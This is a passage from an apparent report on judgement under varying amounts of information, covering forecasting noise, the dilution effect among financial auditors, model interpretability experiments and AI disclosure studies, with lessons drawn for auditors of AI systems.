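E is the average, Var the variance, and Cov the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean knowing the future. Noise is the variation in Z that is unrelated to Z*. Researchers can estimate all three from forecasts and outcomes alone, without knowing which cues the forecasters saw, as the lens model requires.

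Satopää and colleagues applied this to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Each year, the tournament's organisers named the top 2 per cent of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together the following year. On 140 questions, the superforecasters compared with other participants as follows.

| Group | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
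| Trained teams | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The superforecasters extracted more information, but this contributed least to their advantage. Less noise cut their expected Brier score by 16.9 per cent relative to trained teams, less bias by 10.0 per cent and more information by 6.4 per cent. Noise reduction therefore accounts for about half of the improvement that the model explains, and the share is about the same in the comparison with untrained individuals. These results point more towards discipline than towards spotting subtle clues that others missed, the skill that earlier accounts had praised.

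The selection of superforecasters complicates this conclusion. A very noisy forecaster would have had little chance of finishing in the top 2 per cent, so the group's low noise is partly a result of selection. The training experiment avoids this problem because the organisers assigned people to training at random. Among people working alone, training reduced noise from 0.91 to 0.70 but left the information component at 0.34, meaning that they got no more out of the news than before. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from lower noise, although the organisers had designed the training to reduce bias.

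Teamwork, by contrast, helped people use more information. Among trained forecasters, the information component was 0.31 for individuals and 0.45 for teams. The difference mattered more as the closing date approached and more news became available. Team members could see and challenge one another's predictions, which probably helped them find relevant facts and discard bad ones.

Satopää and colleagues use "noise" to mean more than inconsistency. It includes overconfidence, because probabilities that are too extreme add variation unrelated to the outcome. It can also include shared mistakes. If everyone on a team believes the same false rumour, their forecasts can agree perfectly and still be noisy. The noise term could also absorb systematic errors that the model doesn't represent, although the researchers' tests on simulated data make this a less likely explanation for the main result.

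They estimate that removing all noise would roughly halve the error of an ordinary group, while removing all bias or supplying all the missing information would each cut it by about a quarter. It would be rash to apply these proportions to AI audits, because tournament participants could read any public news they liked and so already had much of the useful evidence. An auditor who can only query a model from outside may lack the decisive evidence, and reducing noise in the auditor's judgements would not make up for that.

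### Averaging several judges

Averaging offers a way to reduce noise without withholding information from anyone. Suppose two auditors' risk ratings of the same systems have a correlation, or reliability, of 0.6. This means that 60 per cent of the variation in each auditor's ratings reflects something they both see in the systems, and 40 per cent is individual noise. If three such auditors work independently and average their ratings, the common part stays at 60, but the noise falls to a third of 40, or about 13. The reliability of the average is therefore 60 divided by 73, or 0.82. For any number of judges k and a single-judge reliability ρ, the formula is

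reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A second auditor raises the reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 and a third raises it to 0.82, but five auditors reach only 0.88.

Averaging can also recover the accuracy lost to extra cues in the lens model example, where more disclosure reduced one auditor's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.73. If three auditors with the same weighting read the larger file separately and average their ratings, their accuracy rises to 0.81, close to the 0.82 that a single auditor would have reached by staying as consistent with the larger file as with the smaller one.

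Data from real forecasts support the principle, though the gains are usually smaller. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining forecasts*, reports 30 comparisons where equally weighted averages reduced error by about 12.5 per cent compared with the typical individual forecast (range 3 to 24 per cent). Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators*, applied their model to ways of combining the tournament forecasts and found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and drew more information from the group.

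The formula requires the judges' errors to be independent. Three auditors who read the same misleading summary from a developer will tend to make the same mistake, and averaging their ratings will keep that mistake while making the result look more reliable. Discussing the case before writing down ratings also loses some of the benefit of averaging, because one auditor's mistake can spread to the others. Averaging also suits ratings and probabilities better than searches. If one auditor in three finds a real backdoor, the right response is to investigate it, but a majority vote would dismiss it.

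## Financial auditors given irrelevant or bulky evidence

Averaging the items of evidence within one judgement produces the dilution effect, although averaging several people's judgements usually improves them. Since the early 1990s, researchers have looked for this effect among financial auditors, whose work resembles AI auditing. They examine an organisation from outside, depend heavily on records it prepares, and give an opinion that investors and lenders rely on.

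### How irrelevant facts weaken a warning sign

Suppose one company in ten has a material misstatement in its accounts, meaning an error or falsehood large enough to mislead a reader. An auditor finds a warning sign that is four times as likely to appear in misstated accounts as in sound ones. The odds of a misstatement were 1 to 9 before the discovery. Multiplying them by four gives 4 to 9, or a 31 per cent chance.

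The auditor then learns three facts about the company's payroll, its history and its office lease, each equally likely whether the accounts are misstated or sound. Their likelihood ratios are all 1, so the estimated chance of misstatement should stay at 31 per cent. But an auditor who averages these with the earlier ratio of 4 gets (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75. The odds become 1.75 to 9, and the estimate falls to 16 per cent, although none of the new facts is evidence that the accounts are sound.

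| Invented example, starting from a 10% chance | Correct chance | Chance after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One warning sign (4) | 31% | 31% |
| The sign and three irrelevant facts (4, 1, 1, 1) | 31% | 16% |
| A reassuring sign and three irrelevant facts (¼, 1, 1, 1) | 3% | 8% |
| A strong and a weak warning sign (4, 2) | 47% | 25% |

The third row shows that averaging also raises estimates that should be low. In the last row both items are relevant, but the second sign lowers the auditor's concern when it should raise it. Lambert and Peytcheva (2020), in *When Is the Averaging Effect Present in Auditor Judgments?*, describe this averaging effect as a robust finding in cognitive psychology. People judge evidence that all points the same way as if averaging its strength, so several items together can seem weaker than the strongest one alone.

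The dilution effect can be described as averaging, but psychologists have also explained it by resemblance. *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) traces the effect to experiments that Nisbett and colleagues published in 1981. Participants predicted, for example, how much electric shock a person would tolerate. Their predictions became less extreme when they also received irrelevant facts about the person, perhaps because the person no longer fit a type as closely. Similarly, a company with suspicious sales figures may seem less like an auditor's idea of a fraudulent client after the auditor has read twenty pages about its pension plan and warehouses.

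### Fraud judgements with irrelevant papers in the file

Hackenbrack (1992), in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, gave auditors two tasks. In the first, they read a fictional company's file, which described an event that made fraud more or less likely and included working papers with no bearing on fraud, and then stated how much their estimate of the fraud risk had changed. In the second, they rated relevant events without the other papers, five that increased the risk and five that reduced it. Their estimates changed less when the irrelevant papers accompanied the event.

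Some of those papers were favourable to the company, some unfavourable and some neutral. When the event suggested that fraud was more likely, the favourable and unfavourable papers both weakened its effect more than the neutral ones did. They may have made the case look less like a typical fraud. A general good or bad impression of the company can't explain the result, because the unfavourable papers would then have made fraud look more likely. When the event suggested that fraud was less likely, the neutral papers weakened its effect as much as the others did.

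Because the two tasks used different scales, Hackenbrack had to convert one set of ratings before comparing them. Hoffman and Patton (1997) used a simpler design in *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*. Each auditor estimated the likelihood of fraud in six cases, and the researchers compared cases that had only relevant evidence with cases that also had irrelevant evidence. The estimates were again lower with the irrelevant evidence, and it made no difference whether it was favourable or unfavourable.

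Because real audits differ from invented cases in many ways, Waller and Zimbelman (2003), in *A cognitive footprint in archival data*, looked for the effect in archival records and presented their work as generalising it from the laboratory to the field. These records avoid the objection that auditors take less care over a made-up client. However, they are weaker evidence of cause than experiments, because nobody randomly assigns irrelevant facts to real clients.

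### Perry's re-examination

Perry adapted her experiment from one Glover published in the 1990s. Participants used the results of four checks on accounts receivable (the money customers owe) to rate the risk of misstatement for three invented clients on a scale from 1 to 9. Later they saw the same results alongside material on inventory, payroll, suppliers' bills and equipment. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 9. The table gives the averages for the 149 people in Perry's main tests.

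| Client | Risk, relevant evidence only | Risk, irrelevant evidence added | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adgrow (high risk) | 6.23 | 5.69 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| KwikFoods (high risk) | 6.09 | 5.87 | 6.20 | 6.03 |
| Medley (low risk) | 2.07 | 2.96 | 7.30 | 6.72 |

All three risk ratings moved towards the middle, as the theory predicts. For Adgrow and Medley, a change this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. The KwikFoods result was weaker. It met the usual 5 per cent threshold only on a test for a change in the predicted direction, not on one that allows for changes in either direction (p = 0.061).

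The irrelevant material shrank the gap between the ratings for Adgrow and Medley, a risky client and a safe one, by about a third, from 4.2 points to 2.7 on a nine-point scale. This matters to someone who uses the ratings to decide which client needs more work.

Confidence barely changed for Adgrow and fell a little for the other two clients, whereas it had risen among Slovic's handicappers. Perhaps accountants recognise that payroll records don't help them judge customers' debts, but still can't keep those records from affecting the rating.

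Only 28 per cent of Perry's full sample worked as auditors at the time. She emailed 6,904 licensed accountants in one city and received 41 questionnaires. She also had no comparison group that judged the same short case twice, so some of the movement could come from tiredness, because people who answer carelessly tend to drift towards the middle of a scale whatever they have read.

### Experience, time pressure and accountability

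Higher-ranking auditors seem to be better protected against dilution. In a 1999 experiment that Perry describes, Shelton asked auditors whether a company was likely to stay in business. Irrelevant information made the judgements of audit seniors, who run much of the daily work, less extreme, but had no significant effect on managers and partners. Auditors may well learn from years of practice what to ignore in a familiar kind of file. However, each person judged only one case, so the experiment could have missed a small effect among managers and partners.

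Glover found that auditors under time pressure gave less weight to irrelevant material, although some dilution remained. He thought they had started to filter what they read. Most of the other experiments on time pressure that Perry reviews found that it made auditors less effective. An experiment by Braun in 2000 may explain the conflict. The auditors' main task was to record evidence of errors in a company's inventory, and they did this as well under time pressure as without it. But they got worse at a secondary task, noticing features of the client that might indicate fraud. Hurried auditors may ignore whatever falls outside the question they were given, which improves their answer to it but could make them miss a problem they weren't asked about.

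Accountability has had mixed effects. Hoffman and Patton told some auditors that they might have to defend their answers before a panel of experienced colleagues. These auditors gave higher estimates of fraud risk than those who expected to remain anonymous, but irrelevant evidence diluted both groups' judgements. Glover also found that accountability did not change the amount of dilution. By contrast, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus's *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* found that accountability affected both how often internal auditors' judgements were diluted and by how much. The level of management to which the auditors reported made no significant difference.

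Perry expected a heavier workload to increase dilution. Half of her participants, the heavy-workload group, judged short cases from all three clients before they saw any long file, while the others started with one client. The ratings for KwikFoods and Medley changed more under the heavy workload, but those for Adgrow did not. However, both groups judged the same cases, only in a different order. The heavy-workload group saw other clients' cases between its short and long KwikFoods cases, while the other group went straight from one to the other. Perry also counted changes in either direction as dilution for this test, so participants who had forgotten their first rating and answered inconsistently would appear to show more dilution.

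Perry reminded some participants of the rules by giving them a page of standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, but found no significant benefit. Checklists may do harm. In a 2012 experiment by Wood, auditors who worked through a list of fraud risk factors showed more dilution than those without one, possibly because the list drew attention to how little the client resembled a typical fraud. In a 1997 study by other researchers, auditors judged fraud risk best with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and next best with a statistical model that combined the factors for them. Both groups did better than auditors who had a checklist or no aid.

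### Experts disagree about what is irrelevant

All of these experiments depend on the researchers' decision about which facts are irrelevant. Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017) tested that decision in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* by asking seven experienced managers at large accounting firms in Norway to classify 41 facts connected with fraud. Only five of the facts indicated fraud according to all seven managers. Four of the seven considered it a sign of fraud when a client's managers defend improper accounting by arguing that the sums are too small to matter, while others saw this as unfavourable but not as evidence of fraud.

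Eilifsen and colleagues built their first experiment around three of the five agreed signs. Of the 174 people who completed it, mostly auditors or auditing students, 58 rejected at least one of the three. The researchers excluded these 58, along with eight people who thought that all the supposedly irrelevant facts indicated fraud. That left 108 participants, 70 of them practising auditors.

If honest professionals disagree this much, some of what experimenters call dilution may be reasonable. An auditor who believes a favourable fact makes fraud slightly less likely should lower their estimate of the fraud risk. Participants may also assume they were given a fact because it mattered. Eilifsen and colleagues doubt that this assumption explains much in auditing, since auditors sort useful documents from useless ones every day. Still, the disagreement makes it riskier to trim a file for auditors,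 because another expert might have kept what the first one removed.

The experiment tested whether stating the question differently reduces dilution. Some auditors worked with probabilities and others with frequencies, meaning counts of clients. In an invented example of the frequency format, 10 of 1,000 clients commit fraud. A warning sign appears at 8 of those 10 and at 99 of the 990 honest clients, so about 7 per cent of the clients with the sign (8 of 107) are fraudulent. The counts show how rare fraud is, which people easily forget when they hear that the sign appears in 80 per cent of frauds.

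After making a first estimate from the three signs of fraud, participants received three more facts, which were all favourable, all neutral or all unfavourable. Favourable facts reduced the estimate by 25 percentage points among auditors who used probabilities, but by only 8 points among those who used frequencies. Favourable facts matter most in practice, because a dishonest client has a strong incentive to supply them. With neutral or unfavourable facts, the format made no significant difference to the average change. When the researchers kept only the 63 people who had classified every fact as intended, the benefit of frequencies depended on measuring the size of each change and ignoring its direction.

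The lower estimates were not necessarily less accurate. The researchers calculated that the correct answer for a client of this kind was about 8 per cent. The first estimates missed that figure by an average of 54 percentage points with probabilities and 29 with frequencies, and errors of that size must be mostly overestimates. The calculation left out the three signs of fraud, so the true answer was higher than 8 per cent. Even so, many auditors probably started too high, and dilution may have brought them closer to the truth, even though irrelevant evidence did not justify lowering their estimates. Making a judgement more moderate harms accuracy only if the first judgement was about right or already too moderate.

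### When the file is merely large

Adding irrelevant papers also makes a file longer, so most of these experiments can't separate the effect of irrelevance from the effect of length. The Norwegian experiment comes closest because it added only three short facts, which is too few to overload anyone.

Hartmann and Weißenberger's (2023) systematic review, *Information overload research in accounting*, explains the distinction with an argument Iselin made in 1996. Each relevant item reduces uncertainty, though by less and less as the file grows, and uses some of the reader's limited capacity. Decisions therefore improve at first and get worse once the second effect outweighs the first. An irrelevant item uses capacity without reducing uncertainty, so it makes decisions worse from the start.

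The idea of a peak comes from psychologists in the 1960s, who had groups play a tactical game about invading an island. The groups linked their decisions best when they received a moderate amount of information. Groups of more abstract thinkers did better, but both kinds of group did best with the same amount. Hartmann and Weißenberger point out that linking more information doesn't guarantee a better decision, because people can skilfully combine useless facts.

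They then collected the accounting studies and counted how many found significant relationships between the amount of information and each measure of judgement.

| Measure | Pattern as information increases |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Likely to fall beyond a certain point |
| Agreement between judges | Falls |
| Consistency of the same judge | Falls |
| Calibration | Falls |
| Confidence | No significant change in most studies |
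| Time taken and feeling of overload | Rise |

Accuracy falls only beyond a certain point, so the review does not support withholding information in general. It gives more reason to worry about consistency and agreement. The finding on confidence differs from Oskamp's but leads to a similar problem, because people become overconfident if their accuracy falls while their confidence stays the same.

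Many of the studies asked people to predict from financial figures whether companies would get into difficulty. The experimenter chose the figures and knew the outcome, and participants didn't have to search for a hidden document. Counting significant results doesn't measure the size of the effects, and accuracy may start to fall at different points in different tasks.

### Untidy files and mixed formats

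A real client's file may be untidy as well as large. *Client data files and auditor skepticism* reports two experiments in which participants examined a client's list of unpaid customer bills. The researchers varied whether the list contained minor errors and whether it included a lot of information that auditors did not need.

The first experiment tracked the eye movements of 37 auditing students. They stopped to look at more points on the page when the list had errors, a sign that they found it harder to read. Extra information added to the difficulty most when errors were present. Students who had more trouble reading also became more suspicious and wanted more checks. In the second experiment, 97 accounting professionals thought a misstatement was more likely, and chose to test a larger sample of bills, when the list had errors. Among those who saw errors, extra information increased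 the sample further but did not significantly change their estimate of the risk.

The dilution effect would predict the opposite, that harmless extra data should make the errors less alarming. The researchers attribute the result to the effort of reading, because people tend to regard text that is hard to process as less truthful. Extra material may therefore reassure or alarm auditors depending on its form. Tidy pages about unrelated matters can make a client look ordinary, while a crowded spreadsheet containing mistakes can make the client look careless or dishonest.

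Variety had a similar effect in *A Potential Unintended Consequence of "Big Data"*, an experiment in which 120 auditors judged whether a company's inventory had lost value. Some read a traditional memo, while others received more varied evidence, such as emails or charts. The second group rated the risk higher and recommended larger write-downs (reductions in the inventory's stated value). The researchers had expected varied evidence to seem more ambiguous. Time pressure made these auditors even more cautious, whereas it had made Glover's auditors better at ignoring irrelevant information. A section on payroll is easier to skip in a hurry than evidence that comes in several forms and might all be relevant.

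Experience may help auditors less when the material is untidy. Järvinen (2012), in *Factors Influencing Auditors' Information Usage*, analysed 271 responses from certified auditors, uncertified auditors and students deciding whether to accept or keep a client. The experienced auditors generally used information more efficiently, measured by time taken and number of items used, but only when the information was reliable.

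### Whether more caution is better judgement

In the experiment with untidy lists, part of the auditors' extra caution was justified. Minor errors suggest that a client's staff are careless, and a careful auditor would check more. Irrelevant columns are not a sign of carelessness, so the additional checks they prompted are harder to defend. The extra caution may still look like an improvement, because regulators usually complain that auditors are not sceptical enough.

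Those checks also leave less time to test other accounts. Suppose an auditor has time to test 120 entries from two accounts. One is untidy but sound, and the other is tidy, but 2 per cent of its entries are fraudulent. If the auditor tests 60 entries from each, the chance of finding at least one fraudulent entry is 70 per cent. If scepticism about the untidy account leads the auditor to test 90 of its entries and only 30 from the tidy one, the chance falls to 45 per cent.

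Caution does not repair the damage from dilution either. Dilution makes risky and safe clients look more alike, as they did in Perry's ratings of Adgrow and Medley. An auditor who then adds a point to every client's risk rating will miss fewer bad clients and accuse more good ones, but will be no better at telling them apart. Hoffman and Patton's accountable auditors may have shifted their fraud estimates upward in this way. Excessive write-downs also misinform investors by understating the value of a company's stock.

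More information can also lead auditors to add work that doesn't help. Emory Business' *How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk?* (2012) describes a study in which audit seniors adjusted their plans in response to a possible fraud. Those with better access to information about a weakness in the client's controls produced lower-quality plans, and tended to propose changes that were inefficient and did not help to detect the fraud. The weakness was relevant, so dilution alone can't easily explain this result.

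### Detail that helps auditors weigh evidence

More detail can improve how auditors use evidence when it explains how someone reached a conclusion. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) asked 98 audit managers to review an insurance claims reserve, the money a company sets aside for claims it expects to pay. A specialist's report indicated that the client's reserve was $28 million too low. The researchers told half the managers that a human expert at their firm had produced the report and the other half that the firm's AI system had. Within each group, some managers received a brief outline of the method and assumptions and others received a fuller account.

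Managers given the brief outline proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI system than when the same evidence came from the human expert. Those given the fuller account relied more on the system and less on the expert, and proposed similar corrections whichever source the evidence came from. The detail apparently led them to judge the analysis itself and pay less attention to its source.

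The experiment had no correct figure for the reserve, so it can't show whether the fuller account made the managers more accurate. But it is hard to justify treating identical evidence differently because of its source, and the additional detail removed that difference. It also made managers trust the human expert less, so a developer who hopes to win auditors over with a long explanation may not succeed.

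Auditors may also neglect a good analysis because they did not help design it. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes research on data analytics, software that searches a client's records for suspicious patterns. Auditors were less likely to follow up red flags from a test they had not helped to develop. The researchers found an inexpensive measure that significantly improved auditors' performance with tests designed by others.

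## People shown more of a machine: a simulated nuclear plant and a transparent pricing model

AI auditors examine machines as well as records. They have to judge whether something is wrong with a system, and they may see only its answers or also how it reaches them. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on similar tasks, showing some people more of a machine than they showed others.

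### Diagnosing an accident in a simulated plant

In a 2022 experiment in the journal *Ergonomics*, participants had to diagnose an accident in a simulated nuclear power plant. The researchers varied how much information participants could open and how many times they had to give a judgement. People who could open more information did so, but thought about it less deeply and diagnosed the accident less accurately. Giving several judgements instead of one made no significant difference.

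That last result only partly answers the doubt about repetition in Oskamp's and Slovic's experiments. It suggests that judging a case several times doesn't in itself make people less accurate, but it doesn't show whether repetition makes them more confident.

The researchers thought accuracy fell partly because of overload and partly because participants chose unwisely how to process the information. An invented example shows how that choice can matter even when the amount of reading stays the same. Suppose an operator has time to study 12 readings, and only six of the plant's readings can distinguish one leak from another. An operator who picks at random will see about five of those six if the screen shows 15 readings, but only about one if it shows 60. An operator who knows where to look will see all six on either screen.

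People who search for information poorly may also reason poorly about what they find. In a related experiment, participants located leaks in eight simulated faults, and how they searched for information was closely related to how they combined it.

Rieu, Loibl and Leuders (2024) found something similar among 81 trainee teachers, who had to work out virtual students' misconceptions about decimal fractions from the students' answers to tasks. When the researchers restricted the available information, the trainees chose a greater share of tasks that could reveal the misconception, and their judgements became more accurate.

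The plant researchers advised designers to limit the growth of information and users to make better use of what they had instead of taking in more. The advice to users suits an audit better because it doesn't reduce the auditor's access.

However, making people ask for each item does not reliably solve the problem. In another simulated plant, displays that let people query or filter the readings did not help diagnosis as the researchers had expected. People who scanned an ordinary display reached their first correct hypothesis soonest and found the work least demanding.

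### A pricing model with visible workings

Participants in the plant experiments knew that something had gone wrong. Auditors often face a system that is right most of the time, and have to notice when it isn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this problem in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, in most cases with help from a statistical model. The simpler version of the model used two facts about each apartment:

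price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used eight facts, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave nearly every apartment the same rounded prediction. The groups therefore differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

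In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and estimated the price themselves. A comparison group worked without a model.

Seeing a model's workings helped people predict its output only if the model was simple. People who saw the two-fact formula guessed its predictions best. Those who saw the eight-fact formula did worse than even the people who saw no formula, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found a similar limit in a study of 1,000 people, who worked out a model's prediction less accurately the more operations it needed. The two-fact formula takes four steps of arithmetic, and one of the same form with eight facts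 takes sixteen.

On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates. People who saw the simple formula understood the model better than those given the complex hidden one, but they followed it no more closely. They reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

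### Missing a $700,000 mistake

Neither version of the model accounted for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. To exploit this, the researchers invented an apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-fact formula values it at $1,516,000, against $816,000 for an apartment of the same size with one bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected the inflated prediction less than people who couldn't, even though they could see that it added $350,000 for each bathroom.

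| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Visible workings and correction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
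| 4, with warning | 403 | Message about the odd layout | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The effect was modest. If we picked at random one person who saw the model's workings and one who didn't, a rough conversion of the test results implies that the second would depart further from the model's inflated figure about 55 per cent of the time in the first experiment, and about 60 per cent in the second and in the fourth when there was no warning. With no effect, this would happen 50 per cent of the time.

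A second unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, gave less clear results. In the first two experiments, seeing the model's workings did not significantly change how far people departed from its prediction, but people who saw them made estimates further from the true price. The comparison group, which had no model, did worse than the others on ordinary apartments but better on this one.

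Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing the model's formula made people's price estimates worse. The numbers in the formula may have distracted them from the apartment itself. People's earlier guesses about the model's prediction may also have influenced their estimates. Those who couldn't see the formula tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would allow for the apartment's strange layout, so they guessed a low prediction. That guess was still on the screen when they estimated the price, so their mistake about the model may have made their estimates more accurate.

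The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people who saw the model's workings still corrected the error less, so earlier guesses can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message made people more sceptical of the prediction and largely removed the disadvantage of seeing the workings. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining difference was not significant (p = 0.10), but a small disadvantage may have persisted.

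In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, which may have made them look harder at each apartment. But the researchers also shortened the practice session, so the new order may not be the only reason the disadvantage disappeared.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend asking people for their own prediction first, hiding a model's workings until the user requests them, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. An auditor could easily adopt the first recommendation. Flagging unusual cases is harder. The researchers knew which apartments were odd, but an auditor searching for an unknown fault may not know what an odd case looks like.

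The researchers explain that they could easily see from the formula that the model would overvalue additional bathrooms, and they used this to design the misleading apartments. That would have been harder if the model had been hidden. So the information that made casual users worse at catching an error helped the researchers, who were deliberately looking for one, and an auditor's work is closer to the researchers'.

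### Labels for good and bad AI systems

Much of what developers disclose, such as a test score, is simpler than a formula. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) compared different amounts of such disclosure. Their 330 participants each faced 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems.

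Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. All the good systems had a high accuracy score and high-quality training data. The bad ones all had poor data, but a third of them still had a high accuracy score, as a real system might if it tested well but performed badly in use. Under partial disclosure, participants saw only the accuracy score. Under full disclosure, they also saw the data quality, so they could tell for certain which systems were good.

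The middle columns of this table follow from the design. The last converts the measured gain in earnings into right answers.

| Bad systems in the pool | System picked at random is right | System picked by accuracy score is right | Extra right answers per ten decisions with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

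The score helped people choose between systems but had no significant effect on how often they used one. The researchers expected, based on earlier studies, that people working alone would be right about 55 per cent of the time. When nine out of ten systems were bad, anyone with only the score should therefore have ignored them all, but participants without full disclosure still delegated about a third of their decisions to a system.

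Experience did not help much either. Participants learned after every decision whether it was right, yet their estimates of how many systems were bad did not significantly improve. They guessed too high when bad systems were rare and too low when bad systems were common. Quick feedback works well for weather forecasters but was not enough here, perhaps because participants faced a new pool of systems after each decision.

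Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure only where nine out of ten systems were bad. With it, participants got about three more decisions right in every ten than with no disclosure, roughly eleven times the gain from the accuracy score alone. But they handed over only 58 per cent of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right nine times in ten. As a result, they lost an average of about five right answers out of 30. The researchers' possible explanations include overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI.

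The paper concludes that regulators should prefer a few usable disclosures to exhaustive ones. As evidence, it notes that people with partial disclosure and few bad systems performed as well as people with full disclosure and many bad systems. But the two groups chose from very different pools. When the pool was the same, people with full disclosure did far better. Full disclosure also added only one rating, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer hands over hundreds of pages. The results do support disclosing whatever separates good systems from bad, which partial disclosure left out.

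A short statement about a system's errors can also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 175 university students acted as clinicians and classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease. One group was told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, another that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and a third was told neither. The two statements are equivalent, but only the first draws attention to mistakes. According to the paper's title, warning people about error made them less likely to take on the AI's bias.

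Presentation affects professionals too. Royal Melbourne Hospital's *Artificial intelligence changes the way radiologists read scans* describes a study in which ten radiologists examined 140 chest X-rays for lung nodules and masses. They worked without AI or with its findings displayed in one of three ways: text alone, text with a confidence score, or text with a confidence score and an overlay on the image. The type of display affected their accuracy, and their preferences did not match their performance. An auditor's preference for a fuller display is likewise weak evidence that it improves the audit.

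### How far these results reach

The pricing experiments are earlier work on very simple models. Anyone who can choose the inputs to such a formula can work it out from the predictions. Adding one bathroom and keeping everything else the same reveals the $350,000 per bathroom. Three well-chosen apartments are enough to recover the whole two-fact formula, and nine are enough for the eight-fact version, provided the predictions are not rounded. The experiments therefore tested how to display information more than whether auditors need access to it.

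A large AI model has far too many parameters for anyone to read through, and no practical number of queries would recover them all. Auditors need tools to study its internals, so experiments with those tools are a better guide to how much white-box access helps.

Participants in the pricing study couldn't run queries. They took the apartments in the order given, for a flat payment of $1.00 to $2.50, and nobody asked them to look for faults. Erlei's participants spent about 25 minutes on the whole study and could not test a system before relying on it. An auditor with weeks to work could try the same system on a hundred cases and would soon find that it was right only 15 per cent of the time, whatever its accuracy score. Because of these differences, the experiments probably exaggerate the harm that more information would do in a real audit.

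It is less clear that expertise would protect auditors. Research with simulated plants suggests that students doing suitably simplified tasks can have about the same mental workload as expert operators, so testing students instead of experts is not always a serious weakness. But a similar workload doesn't guarantee similar judgement, since an expert may know which readings to ignore.

Experts' habits can also lead them to wrong judgements. Neal, MacLean and colleagues report in *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists' Diagnostic Reasoning* that psychologists tend to look for information that supports the diagnosis they have in mind. More access gives someone with this habit more places to find support.

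Working with colleagues does not reliably prevent confirmation bias. Andersen et al. (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, re-examined data from five crews of licensed nuclear operators and found the bias among them as they faced simulated emergencies that their written procedures did not fully cover. Some operators also made mistakes by applying knowledge of their own plant that didn't fit the simulated one. Five crews are too few to show how common such errors are, but auditors who move from one developer's systems to another's could make the same kind of mistake.

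## Organising what a reviewer sees: an aircraft safety file and forensic laboratories

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers who supplied the information had no stake in the answer. In real reviews, the people who assemble the material often do, and they may give the reviewer a huge file or mention the expected conclusion along with the evidence. After the British Ministry of Defence lost an aircraft in 2006, it learned how much can go unnoticed in a large safety file. Forensic scientists have studied how background information influences examiners, and have tried to control when examiners receive it.

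### The Nimrod safety file

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led a two-year inquiry into the wider causes, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

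New regulations in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

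According to the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

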